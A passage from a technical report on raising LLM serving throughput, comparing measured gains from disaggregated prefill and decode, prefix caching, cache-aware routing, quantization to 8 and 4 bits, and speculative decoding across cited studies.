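Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* how much the result depends on those limits. They simulated Llama-2-70B on A100s at 12 requests per second and counted the requests that met both limits.

| Limit for the first token | Limit per later token | On time, shared chips with chunking | On time, separate chips |
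|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds | 60 milliseconds | 7% | 98% |
| 5 seconds | 250 milliseconds | 97% | 42% |
| 6 seconds | 100 milliseconds | 16% | 50% |

When prefill and decoding run on separate chips, tokens come out steadily, but fewer chips are available for prefill, so users wait longer for the first token. Zuo and colleagues also built a hybrid in which every chip does both kinds of work, in differing proportions. On eight real A100s with Qwen2.5 models, the hybrid served 9 to 47% more requests on time than shared chips and 29 to 77% more than separate ones. Those figures imply that, under the looser of two per-token time limits, shared chips with chunked prompts served roughly 1.3 to 1.4× as many requests on time as separate chips. DistServe's gain of 2 to 4.6× over an older vLLM is therefore weak evidence of what an operator who already chunks prompts would gain from separating the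 two kinds of work.

How well separating prefill from decode works also depends on the traffic and the equipment. In *Beyond the Buzz*, Mitra, Borkar and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) simulated hundreds of thousands of configurations and found the largest benefits with long inputs and models of more than 10 billion weights. For DeepSeek-R1, 3.5 prefill chips per decode chip worked well when replies could be slow, but fast replies needed a much lower ratio. A fleet with a fixed split therefore loses capacity when its traffic changes. *Crossflow* (2026) adds that operators keep spare capacity in both groups to absorb these changes.

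The link between the groups can matter even more. In DistServe's tests, moving the cache took less than 0.1% of the total time. In Verma's tests, chips in a single machine exchanged the cache through the machine's ordinary memory, and 30 short requests hadn't finished after six minutes.

Splitwise, from about the same time as DistServe, separates the stages in the same way. Mooncake, which serves Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi, adds a large shared cache in ordinary memory and on solid-state drives. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports up to 6.25 times the baseline's throughput in some simulated scenarios, but 1.75 times as many requests under real workloads. Even the smaller figure combines the effects of separation and caching.

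### Reusing shared beginnings

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot, the earlier turns of a conversation, or the previous steps of an agent's task. Prefix caching stores the KV cache for that text so that later requests can reuse it. The serving program compares each new request with the stored text and reuses the cache up to the first difference. A token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so changing one word near the start makes the cache for everything after it unusable.

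The saving grows with the length of the shared text. Kwon and colleagues had LLaMA-13B translate sentences from English to German, with the same instruction and examples before each sentence. vLLM reached 1.67 times the throughput of the best version of Orca when the shared text was 80 tokens long, and 3.58 times when it was 341 tokens long. Part of the gain comes from paging, which Orca lacked.

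For agents, the harder problem is keeping the cache in memory while a tool runs. *Routing and Cache Retention for Multi-Turn LLM Inference* (2026) tested a policy that protects such caches on a single copy of a model. The share of earlier text that dropped out of the cache fell from 13% to 2%, and output rose 37%, from 2,326 to 3,179 tokens per second. Small losses from the cache can thus reduce output considerably. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) argues that the share of text the cache misses matters more than the share it holds. Raising the share held from 90% to 95% halves the input tokens left to process.

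Verma found that prefix caching can change the generated text even though the weights stay the same. The new wording is not necessarily worse, but operators who need identical replies may have to give up some throughput.

### Sending requests to the right chip

A cache helps only if the next request reaches the chip that holds it. An ordinary load balancer spreads a customer's requests over many servers, so each server has to process the same instructions. Sending each customer to a single server keeps the cache useful, but the busiest customers overload their servers. Cache-aware routers are designed to avoid both problems.

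*CacheRoute* (Cheng, 2026) describes a router developed at Meta. It measures how often each customer sends requests, then periodically assigns the busiest customers to servers to even out the expected load. It uses ordinary load balancing for the other customers. Cheng tested it with Llama-3.3-70B on 60 H100s, using artificial requests modeled on a service that answers questions for many businesses. The last two columns show the highest load at which 99% of requests received their first token in time.

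| Router | Input found in the cache | Requests per second, 3.5-second limit | Requests per second, 5-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores caches | 64% | 42 | 80 |
| Always uses the same server for a customer | 87% | 30 | 42 |
| Best earlier method (Preble) | 72% | 76 | 140 |
| CacheRoute | 93% | 176 | 180 |

At the stricter limit, CacheRoute handled 4.2 times as many requests as the router that ignores caches and 2.3 times as many as Preble, which Cheng had to reimplement. It leaves about 7% of the input to process instead of 36%, so the chips do a fifth as much prefill. The second row shows that a high cache rate isn't enough if queues build up. *KVCompass* (Ling et al., 2026) found the same with a different router, which lost 34% of its throughput when it ignored queue lengths.

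On two other workloads with a 32-billion-weight model, CacheRoute found at most 12% of the input in the cache. Its capacity was the same as the ordinary load balancer's on one workload and only half to two-thirds as much on the other. Cheng therefore recommends replaying a copy of real traffic before switching CacheRoute on.

Vendors report gains of a similar size when requests share long beginnings. Red Hat (2026) reports that llm-d, an open-source serving system with a cache-aware router, more than doubled throughput. In an llm-d test on chips from three manufacturers, only the routing changed, and throughput rose in every group of chips. Some reports give only speed. Ben Shabat (2026) cut the wait for the first token from 995 to 287 milliseconds on 16 H200s, but that doesn't show how many more users those chips could serve.

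### What most operators already use

vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, the main open-source serving programs, all have continuous batching and paged memory built in. Agrawal and colleagues listed vLLM and TensorRT-LLM as users of continuous batching as early as 2024. For most models, current versions of vLLM and SGLang also chunk long prompts and reuse shared beginnings unless the operator turns these features off. TensorRT-LLM supports both. The factors of 20 or more over fixed batches therefore belong to the past for anyone who runs one of these programs.

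Using separate chips and cache-aware routing takes more work, because the operator has to divide up the fleet or add a layer in front of it. The tests of 2025 and 2026 mostly found gains of 1.1 to 2.3× over baselines that already used the other methods, though some found losses. These gains also overlap, since better routing and longer cache retention both avoid the same repeated prefill.

Large providers have probably taken much of this gain too. *TraceLab* (2026) analyzed coding sessions with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex and found that about 96% of input tokens were already in the cache. Misses were most common after the user had paused, and after one ten-minute break the model had to process a long session again. Kiely likewise treats cache reuse and cache-aware routing as the starting point for serving coding agents. Smaller operators who run their own models behind an ordinary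 load balancer have more to gain.

### How much slower service would add

A provider can also serve more users by making each of them wait longer. The gain is large when the chips have spare capacity and small when they are nearly full. When Verma raised the load on Qwen3-8B from 4 to 64 requests per second, the chip completed eight times as many requests per second, while the median wait for the first token rose by only a quarter. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports a test of vLLM on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in which throughput rose from 401 to 1,449 tokens per second as arrivals went from 1 to 8 requests per second. Doubling arrivals to 16 per second raised throughput by just 3% more.

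Cheng's results show a similar pattern for longer waits. Raising the wait limit from 3.5 to 5 seconds nearly doubled the capacity of the router that ignores caches, but added only 2% with CacheRoute. The test may not have gone high enough to find CacheRoute's true capacity. Longer waits thus make up for some of the capacity lost to poor routing, so an operator can't add together the full gains from better routing and longer waits.

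Reply speed can matter far more, as the twelvefold difference in SemiAnalysis' figures for Kimi K2.6 shows. But under Epoch AI's fitted formulas, slowing replies from about 65 tokens per second to 36 gains only about 1.2×. Epoch AI's spot checks found speeds near 36, so providers may already be getting most of the gain from slower replies on their standard services. The large gains would then come from slowing fast premium services.

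The gain from slower service also depends on having enough requests to fill the larger batches. To reach the factor of 12, each chip would have to serve about 27 times as many users at once, because each user would receive less than half as many tokens per second. A provider with few customers for a model can't reach that number by changing a setting. Under a binding cap, however, a provider could fill its batches with the unserved requests that would be waiting.

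## Experiments on storing models in fewer bits

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, can free memory for larger batches, provided enough requests are waiting to fill them. Operators have to weigh any gain in throughput against lost accuracy. Developers now release many models in 8 or 4 bits, so much of the gain is already in use.

### Where the error comes from

Most developers have trained their models with 16-bit numbers, usually in a format called BF16. To quantize a model, a program splits its numbers into blocks and picks one scale for each block. It divides each number by its block's scale and rounds the result to the nearest value in a format with fewer bits. Multiplying by the scale later gives an approximation of the original number.

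INT4 can represent 16 evenly spaced integers. FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. The table shows how three scales affect four weights.

| Original weight | Scale 0.05 | Scale 0.0625 | Scale 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| −0.02 | −0.025 | −0.031 | 0 |

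A scale of 0.05 turns the largest weight into exactly 6, the top of the FP4 range, and leaves only small rounding errors. MXFP4, one of two common FP4 variants, can't use that scale because it allows only powers of two. As Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) explain in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, the standard rule rounds the logarithm of the largest number down:

scale = 2^(⌊log₂ of the largest number⌋ − 2)

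In MXFP4, a group of numbers whose largest weight is 0.30 gets a scale of 0.0625, and rounding shrinks that weight by a sixth, to 0.25. NVFP4, Nvidia's variant, stores a more precise scale and shares it among 16 numbers instead of 32. Including the scales, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number and MXFP4 takes 4.25.

The last column shows what happens when the same block also contains an outlier, 3.0. The scale has to rise to 0.5, and three of the four weights become zero. Outliers are most common among activations, the intermediate results that a model calculates for each token. Some activations are 100 times the average, which makes activations harder to quantize than weights.

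Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, measured how much of its average score Llama-3.1-8B keeps when its weights and activations are stored in fewer bits. It kept 99.6% in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. With plain rounding, it kept 95% in NVFP4 and 88% in MXFP4. A more careful method, which spreads outliers over a block and adjusts later weights to offset earlier rounding errors, raised those figures to 96% and 93%.

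### Which numbers to shrink

An operator can quantize the weights alone, the weights and activations together, or the KV cache. Each choice relieves a different bottleneck.

| What the operator quantizes | What it relieves | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Memory space, and reading the weights in decode | Small batches, large models |
| Weights and activations | The same, plus arithmetic | Prefill, large batches |
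| KV cache | Memory space, and reading the cache in decode | Long inputs, many users |

With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the chip converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. It reads a quarter as much data but does just as much arithmetic.

Take a model with 70 billion weights. It needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, or slightly more with the scales. Two A100 chips have 160 gigabytes of memory, so the 16-bit model leaves 20 gigabytes for the KV cache and the 4-bit model leaves 125. Llama-3.1-70B stores about 0.33 megabytes of cache per token, so a request of 2,000 tokens takes 0.66 gigabytes. At the chips' peak speeds, a decode step then works out as follows:

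| Weights | Requests in the batch | Data to read (GB) | Reading time (ms) | Arithmetic time (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30 | 160 | 40 | 7 | 750 |
| 4-bit | 30 | 55 | 14 | 7 | 2,200 |
| 4-bit | 190 | 160 | 40 | 43 | 4,500 |

Reading less data gives a gain of 2.9× on its own, and filling the freed memory with more requests raises it to 6×. Arithmetic is then the limit, so smaller weights can't help further unless the chip also calculates in fewer bits. The 4-bit model would also fit on a single A100, so the operator could run two separate copies and avoid traffic between the chips. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* reports that avoiding this traffic can give a larger gain than quantization.

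The 6× figure is an extreme case, because the 16-bit model barely fits and the calculation ignores prefill. On four A100s, quantizing the weights would raise the memory left for the cache from 180 to 285 gigabytes, only 1.6 times as much.

### Throughput and accuracy measured together

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test, reported in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* They served Llama 3.1 models with vLLM and ran more than 500,000 evaluations. The throughput gains below are averages over seven kinds of task, with many requests in progress at once. The accuracy figures are the share of the 16-bit model's score that each version kept on a set of difficult academic tests.

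| Model | Chips | Gain, 8-bit weights and activations | Score kept | Gain, 4-bit weights only | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1 A6000 | 1.38× | 101.5% | 1.08× | 96.1% |
| 70B | 4 A100s | 1.87× | 97.3% | 1.64× | 97.4% |
| 70B | 4 H100s | 1.77× | 100.0% | 1.55× | 97.4% |
| 405B | 16 A100s | 2.53× | 98.3% | 2.21× | 98.9% |
| 405B | 16 H100s | 3.04× | 99.9% | 3.09× | 98.9% |

The 8-bit format was FP8 on the H100s and INT8, which uses integers, on the older chips. It beat 4-bit weights in four of the five rows, despite taking up twice the space, because it also speeds up the arithmetic. The 405B model gained most. Its 16-bit weights fill 810 of the 1,280 gigabytes on 16 chips, so the baseline had little room for requests.

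The ranking is different in tests with one request at a time, where 4-bit weights cut the 70B model's cost per query by a factor of 2.67 on A100s, compared with 1.81 for INT8. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) reports similar results for models of 9 to 20 billion weights. On an H100, 4-bit weights made Gemma 3 12B 1.37 times as fast at a batch size of 1 but only 1.02 times as fast at 256. An operator with full batches should expect a speedup near the smaller figure unless memory limits the batch size. Memory wasn't scarce for Gemma, whose 16-bit weights need only 25 gigabytes.

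The best evidence for newer models is about energy use. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) compared 28 pairs of BF16 and FP8 configurations on fully loaded chips. FP8 used 27% less energy, and the median score changed by −0.15 points. On eight H100s, the reduction was 21%, which would mean about 1.3 times the throughput if the chips drew the same power with both formats. That is well below what Kurtić and colleagues measured, but the two studies used different models, tasks and baselines, so it isn't clear which figure a typical operator should expect.

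Egiazarian and colleagues tested 4-bit weights and activations together on a B200, which can calculate in FP4. A single layer of Llama-3.3-70B ran up to 3.6 times as fast as in 16 bits, but the whole model ran at most 2.2 times as fast because quantization doesn't speed up every step. Large models kept up to 98 or 99% of their scores. Frumkin and colleagues recovered most of the loss in smaller models by keeping the weights at 4 bits and storing the activations in 6.

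### Reasoning, code and long documents

Short tests are often too noisy to show a small loss. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 problems, and Kadvani and colleagues estimate the standard error of one run at about 3.9 points. The published differences between quantized and 16-bit models range from −3 to +6 points, so they can't show which format is better. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 8-bit models scored within 0.8 points of the original, and models with 4-bit weights scored 0.4 to 1.4 points lower. Two of the 4-bit models scored about 4 points lower on grade-school math.

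Careful quantization can matter more than the number of bits. Kurtić and colleagues found that a model with 4-bit weights kept 98.9% of its original score on coding tests. In *Systematic Characterization of LLM Quantization*, Shi and Ding (2025) found that the HumanEval pass rate of a 13-billion-weight Llama-2 model fell by as much as 92%. The worst method overall used 8-bit integers (INT8). Kurtić and colleagues blame poor tuning for such results. Others had reported a 10-point loss with INT8 on the 405B model, which they reduced to 0.7 points.

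Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so small errors can build up. But Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* that the best methods lowered scores by about 1% or less with 8-bit weights and activations, and by little more with 4-bit weights. Losses were up to four times as large on competition math as on grade-school math. In the tests by Kurtić and colleagues, reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion weights kept 97 to 99.5% of their score when stored with 4-bit weights, while one with 1.5 billion kept 93.5%.

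Storing a model in fewer bits is riskier when inputs are long. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models, mostly on inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Average performance over all tasks fell by less than 1% at 8 bits and by 1.8 to 6.9% at 4 bits, depending on the method. NF4, a 4-bit format that some popular libraries use by default, lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by 59 points and raised Qwen-2.5-72B's by 0.6 points on a test of finding facts in long texts in 26 languages.

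Kurtić and colleagues found a much smaller loss on long inputs: every format kept about 98% of the score or more. They used a better-tuned 4-bit method. They also averaged scores over inputs from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, which may have hidden losses on the longest inputs. Agents tend to send long requests, so an operator who serves them would need to test a 4-bit model on inputs of that length.

### Which chips can use which formats

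A short number format saves computing time only if the chip's circuits can multiply numbers in that format. Otherwise the chip has to convert them first, and the format saves only memory and data movement.

| Chip | Shortest format in common use for arithmetic | Peak speed compared with 16-bit | What FP4 weights save |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | INT8 | 2× | Memory and reading time |
| H100 | FP8 or INT8 | 2× | Memory and reading time |
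| GB200 | FP4 | 4× | Arithmetic time too, with FP4 activations |
| GB300 | FP4 | 6× | Arithmetic time too, with FP4 activations |

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB200 and GB300, multiply FP4 numbers directly (*Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!*, 2026). *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that FP4 runs twice as fast as FP8 on the GB200 and three times as fast on the GB300. AMD's CDNA4 chips also calculate in MXFP4. An A100 can load an FP8 model but calculates in 16 bits, so INT8 is a better choice for operators with A100s.

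A chip with native FP8 support may still run well below its peak FP8 speed. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) reports that an H100 reached between 7 and 70% of its peak, with the lowest percentages on small matrices. *Faster Inference of LLMs using FP8 on the Intel Gaudi* (Lee, Markovich-Golan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel's Gaudi 2 often reached more than 90% of its own peak.

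With weak software, storing a model in fewer bits can make it slower or increase its energy use. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that, in vLLM with 16 requests in progress, a 27-billion-weight model ran 2.3 times as slow in FP8 as in BF16, but 1.2 times as fast in NVFP4. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports two 8-bit methods that used more energy than the 32-bit original. AMD's chips handle FP4 well on a single machine, but *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that they fell behind when operators combined FP4 with separate chips for prefill and decode.

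Comparisons across chip generations combine the effects of the number format and the hardware. Patel and colleagues report that a GB300 rack achieved up to 65 times the throughput of H100s when both used FP8, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used FP4 and the H100s stayed on FP8. The ratio suggests that FP4 added about 1.5× on the same rack, though the two peak figures may come from different settings. A fixed stock of H100s could get neither gain.

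### How much is left

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, to work with most of its weights in MXFP4, so its operators start from 4 bits, as do those of Kimi K2.6. Many of the models that Yang and Armour tested are available from their developers in FP8 or NVFP4 as well as BF16, and Patel and colleagues list FP4 among the techniques that the most prominent services use. Switching from 16 bits to 8 would probably multiply an operator's throughput by 1.3 to 1.9, and by more if the model barely fits into memory. Moving from FP8 to FP4 could perhaps multiply it by another 1.5 on Blackwell chips, but on H100s it would mainly free memory.

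Quantizing the weights further can't raise Epoch AI's ceiling for Kimi K2.6 much, because the calculation already assumes 4-bit weights and arithmetic. Quantizing the KV cache could raise it more, because the calculation assumes an 8-bit cache. Storing the cache in 4 bits would let a GB200 rack hold about 5,700 agent sessions of 128,000 tokens instead of 2,900, and would halve the cache-reading time that limits them.

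It is uncertain whether the model would still work well. Liu and colleagues' smallest model lost 1.3 points with one 4-bit cache method, but its average score fell from 48.7 to 2.5 with another, QuaRot, which they recommend in general. None of their models compresses its cache the way Kimi does. Shi and Ding found that shrinking the cache often slowed replies, but they tested at moderate load, where room for more requests has little value.

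Going below 4 bits has paid off poorly so far. Storing weights in 3 bits instead of 4 reduces reading time by at most a quarter, and the chips in the table have no 3-bit arithmetic. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model on competition math:

| Version | Correct answers | Average tokens per answer |
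|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 85.6% | 5,200 |
| 3-bit weights (GPTQ) | 71.6% | 6,800 |
| 3-bit weights (AWQ) | 47.0% | 23,400 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 66.4% | 8,000 |

Versions that stored only the weights in 4 bits stayed close to the 16-bit model in accuracy and answer length. Even the better 3-bit version generated about a third more tokens, which cancels the time saved in reading the weights. In 52% of its failures, the AWQ version reached the right answer and then kept generating text. Making words such as "wait" less likely shortened quantized models' answers by 12 to 23% on average and in most cases did not lower accuracy.

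Larger models lose less accuracy, and one with 14 billion weights lost only 4% of its average accuracy with 3-bit AWQ. More elaborate formats can store weights in very few bits with a smaller loss, but Kurtić and colleagues note that they are inefficient at batch sizes above 1, which makes them unsuitable for a busy fleet.

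## Experiments on speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, in which the main model checks a lightweight drafter's guesses in one pass, usually speeds up replies, but the checking takes extra arithmetic. Whether the chip can also serve more users depends on how much of its arithmetic capacity would otherwise be idle.

### Draft, check, accept or reject

Suppose the drafter proposes four tokens. The main model processes them in parallel, much as it processes a prompt, and computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position. It reads the weights and the KV cache once for all four. As long as memory bandwidth limits decoding, this pass takes little longer than one for a single token.

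The serving program then goes through the draft from left to right. If the drafter gave token *x* a probability of *q*(*x*) and the main model gives it *p*(*x*), the program accepts the token with this probability:

min(1, *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*))

At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement token with probability proportional to max(0, *p* − *q*). If the program accepts the whole draft, the same pass supplies one more token. A draft of *k* tokens therefore yields between 1 and *k* + 1 tokens.

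This rule preserves the main model's probabilities. Suppose the main model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, while the drafter gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%. The program always accepts "dog" and accepts "cat" three times in four, so accepted drafts produce "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 20%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it rejects "cat" and picks "dog", which brings "dog" to 40%. In general, accepted drafts contribute min(*p*, *q*) and replacements contribute max(0, *p* − *q*). These add up to *p*, so a bad drafter wastes time but doesn't make the answers worse.

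Individual replies can still differ because of rounding. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports such differences in vLLM, though replies also varied with batch size even without drafts. Some methods give up the guarantee to gain speed. *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Medusa, an earlier method, relaxes the acceptance rule when the model picks tokens at random.

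### How many tokens a pass yields

If the program accepts each draft token with probability *a*, independently of the others, the first token survives with probability *a*, the second with *a*², and so on. Adding the one token that every pass supplies gives:

expected tokens per pass = 1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*k* = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, a pass yields about 3.4 tokens. If drafting one token takes a fraction *c* of the time for a main-model pass, the speedup is the expected number of tokens per pass divided by 1 + *kc*.

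Liu and colleagues measured *c* at about 0.125 for a 1-billion-weight drafter with Llama-3-70B, and estimated 0.375 for a 0.6-billion-weight drafter with Qwen3-8B. With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, the formula gives a speedup of 2.2× for the first pair and 1.3× for the second. The best draft length would be five tokens for the first pair and two for the second.

In practice, draft tokens aren't accepted independently of one another, and later guesses tend to be worse. In one test of GLM-4.5-Air, acceptance fell from 92% for the first draft token to 68% for the second and 38% for the third. A constant 92% rate would yield 3.5 tokens per pass, but the measured rates yield at most 3.

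### Where the drafts come from

The original drafter was a separate, smaller language model. A drafter of this kind can guess well, but it needs its own KV cache. According to Liu and colleagues, adding a 0.6-billion-weight drafter to Qwen3-8B raises the cache from 144 to 256 kilobytes per token. When memory limits the batch, the chip can then hold little more than half as many tokens.

EAGLE, a method from 2024, instead attaches a small prediction head to the main model. The head reads the main model's internal results, which contain much of the information needed to guess the next tokens. EAGLE-3 combines results from early, middle and late layers, and trains the head on its own earlier guesses so that errors build up less. These heads add only about 1 to 5% to the memory needed for weights and cache.

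Some developers train such heads together with the main model, an approach called multi-token prediction. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next come with built-in heads. The drafter that needs the least compute, known as n-gram, uses no model and copies phrases that followed the same words earlier in the text.

### The first results

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) introduced the method and reported that it made T5-XXL reply two to three times as fast. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind independently developed the same idea in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023). They paired the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla with a 4-billion-weight drafter on 16 TPU chips. The time per token fell from 14.1 milliseconds to 7.5 for summaries and 5.7 for code, which is easier to predict. Scores on both tasks stayed about the same.

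Chen and colleagues processed one request at a time, which leaves nearly all of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle. *EAGLE* (2024) also tested batches of two to four requests, and even in this small range the speedup shrank as the batch grew.

### Why full batches remove the gain

As a batch grows, it leaves less spare arithmetic capacity for checking draft tokens. For example, suppose a chip needs 8 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic for each token it processes. The table shows its throughput when 80% of draft tokens are accepted, ignoring drafting time and the KV cache.

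| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second, no drafts | Drafts of 1 token | Drafts of 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,500 | 4,500 | 8,400 |
| 40 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 13,400 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 18,000 | 13,400 |
| 160 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 13,400 |

With 20 requests in a batch, four-token drafts raise throughput 3.4-fold. With 160, ordinary decoding already uses all the chip's arithmetic capacity, and four-token drafts reduce throughput by a third because the chip processes five tokens for every 3.4 it keeps. Shorter drafts waste less computation, but they also reduce throughput once the batch is full.

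### What tests at larger batch sizes found

Experiments show the same direction of effect but different break-even points. Liu and colleagues ran vLLM on H100s. *AgentSpec* (2026) also used vLLM, testing a coding agent on competition problems. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), from Meta, cites an earlier vLLM test in which EAGLE went from a gain to a loss.

| Source | Model and drafter | Small batch | Larger batch |
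|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, EAGLE, grade-school math | 1.73× at 1 | 1.21× at 128 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-70B, EAGLE, chat | 1.96× at 1 | 1.72× at 32 |
| *AgentSpec* | Qwen3-8B, EAGLE-3, coding agent | Over 2.5× at 1 | Below 1× above 32 |
| Test cited in *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* | EAGLE | 1.3× at 2 | 0.7× at 48 |

Li and colleagues report a speedup of up to 6.5× for EAGLE-3, but a throughput gain of only 1.38× at a batch size of 64 in the serving program SGLang. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises against using speculative decoding with batches of 64 or more requests. That rule is too strict, since some of these tests still showed gains at batch sizes of 64 and 128.

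The break-even point also depends on the chip. *JS$^2$* (2026) found that speculative decoding continued to help at larger batch sizes on an A100 than on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. At high enough loads, even one-token drafts made serving slower.

Checking a tree of alternative continuations at once uses up a chip's arithmetic capacity even faster. In Liu and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B on math, a tree of 21 draft tokens yielded 2.9 tokens per pass, compared with 2.25 for a chain of three. The tree was slightly faster for a single request, but by a batch size of 64 it was slower than ordinary decoding on every task, while the chain was still faster.

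Careful engineering can preserve more of the gain. Meta's system chooses a draft shape to suit the current batch size and removes pauses in which the GPU waits for the CPU. It made Llama models 1.4 to 2 times as fast at large batch sizes. Llama 3.1 8B even gained more at large batch sizes than at small ones, while the much larger Llama 4 Maverick gained less. Meta runs prefill on separate machines, so these gains apply only to the chips used for decoding.

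### Differences between tasks and models

*SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on Nvidia's B200 chips with 32 requests at a time and three-token drafts. The table shows averages over 11 kinds of task.

| Model | Drafter | Tokens per pass | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | EAGLE-3 | 2.44 | 1.90× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Separate 1B model | 2.44 | 1.60× |
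| Llama 3.3 70B | Copied phrases | 1.41 | 0.88× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Built-in head | 2.55 | 1.45× |
| GPT-OSS 120B | EAGLE-3 | 2.25 | 1.34× |
| Qwen3-Next | Built-in head | 2.81 | 1.20× |

Tokens per pass are a poor guide to the speedup. Qwen3-Next had the most tokens per pass but one of the smallest gains. It is a mixture of experts, like DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. In small batches, draft tokens make the chip read experts it wouldn't otherwise have read, which may explain part of the difference. Mixtures of experts have an advantage at larger batch sizes, because they do little arithmetic per token and so need a larger batch to fill the chip's arithmetic capacity. Abramovich and colleagues found that GPT-OSS could still gain at high batch sizes, though one-token drafts then worked better than three-token drafts.

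The speedup also depends on the kind of text. With EAGLE-3, Llama 3.3 70B produced 3.0 tokens per pass on code, 2.0 on role-play and 1.7 on multilingual tasks. To save time, EAGLE-3 heads usually predict only a reduced vocabulary, which lacked about 22% of the tokens in the multilingual tests. Random sampling also makes guessing harder, and it reduced the speedup for GPT-OSS from 1.34× to 1.06×. Tests that use random tokens as input don't show these differences, and they overstated GPT-OSS's throughput by 23% on average.

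Liu and colleagues measured speedups of 1.64 to 1.80× with EAGLE-3 on Qwen3-8B for reasoning tasks, similar to its gains on ordinary tasks. Drafting with phrases copied from earlier text gave speedups of 1.50 to 1.58×, because long chains of reasoning repeat variables and equations. This method can beat EAGLE-3 when a model edits code and most of the output already appears in the prompt.

### Long contexts

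With long inputs, large batches may still leave some of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, because each added request has its own large KV cache to read. Speculative decoding reads each request's cache once to check several draft tokens, a saving that batching can't provide.

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MagicDec* with Llama-3.1-8B. On eight A100s, the gain grew with batch size once inputs were longer than about 4,000 tokens, a threshold that depends on the model and the chip. They used the same model with a shortened KV cache as the drafter, because even a small separate model would have to read a large cache of its own.

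Their largest gains came on eight H100s serving 41 requests of 100,000 tokens each, where the caches take up about 540 gigabytes and the weights only 16. On text from books, an ordinary decode step took 26 milliseconds. Checking a seven-token draft took only 28.5 milliseconds, but drafting took another 34. Each cycle produced 5.6 tokens per request, so the average time per token fell to 11.4 milliseconds, a 2.3× speedup. The largest speedup on any task was 2.5×. Because the batch size stayed the same, users got faster replies and the chips produced more tokens per second. These figures leave out prefill, which speculative decoding doesn't speed up.

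Speculative decoding can raise throughput less on Kimi K2.6 because the model's cache is compressed. For an agent's request with 128,000 input tokens, 95% of them cached, the fitted estimate above is that data movement takes about twice as long as arithmetic. Speculative decoding could therefore raise throughput to at most about 2× its original level, and less when the chip also has to check tokens that it then rejects.

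The drafter also has to work on long texts. Abramovich and colleagues found that two public EAGLE-3 heads for GPT-OSS were much less accurate on long inputs. The accuracy of heads they trained themselves fell quickly on inputs longer than the training texts, but adjusting how the heads represent positions recovered much of the loss.

### Faster replies or more users

In a live service, traffic determines the batch size. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, Shavit and colleagues, 2026) models this with Little's law, which states that the number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate times the time each request takes. If ten requests arrive per second and each takes 8 seconds, 80 are in progress. If speculative decoding cuts the time to 4 seconds, 40 are in progress, but the chip still completes ten requests per second. It serves more users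 only if more requests arrive, and the speedup shrinks as they fill the batch.

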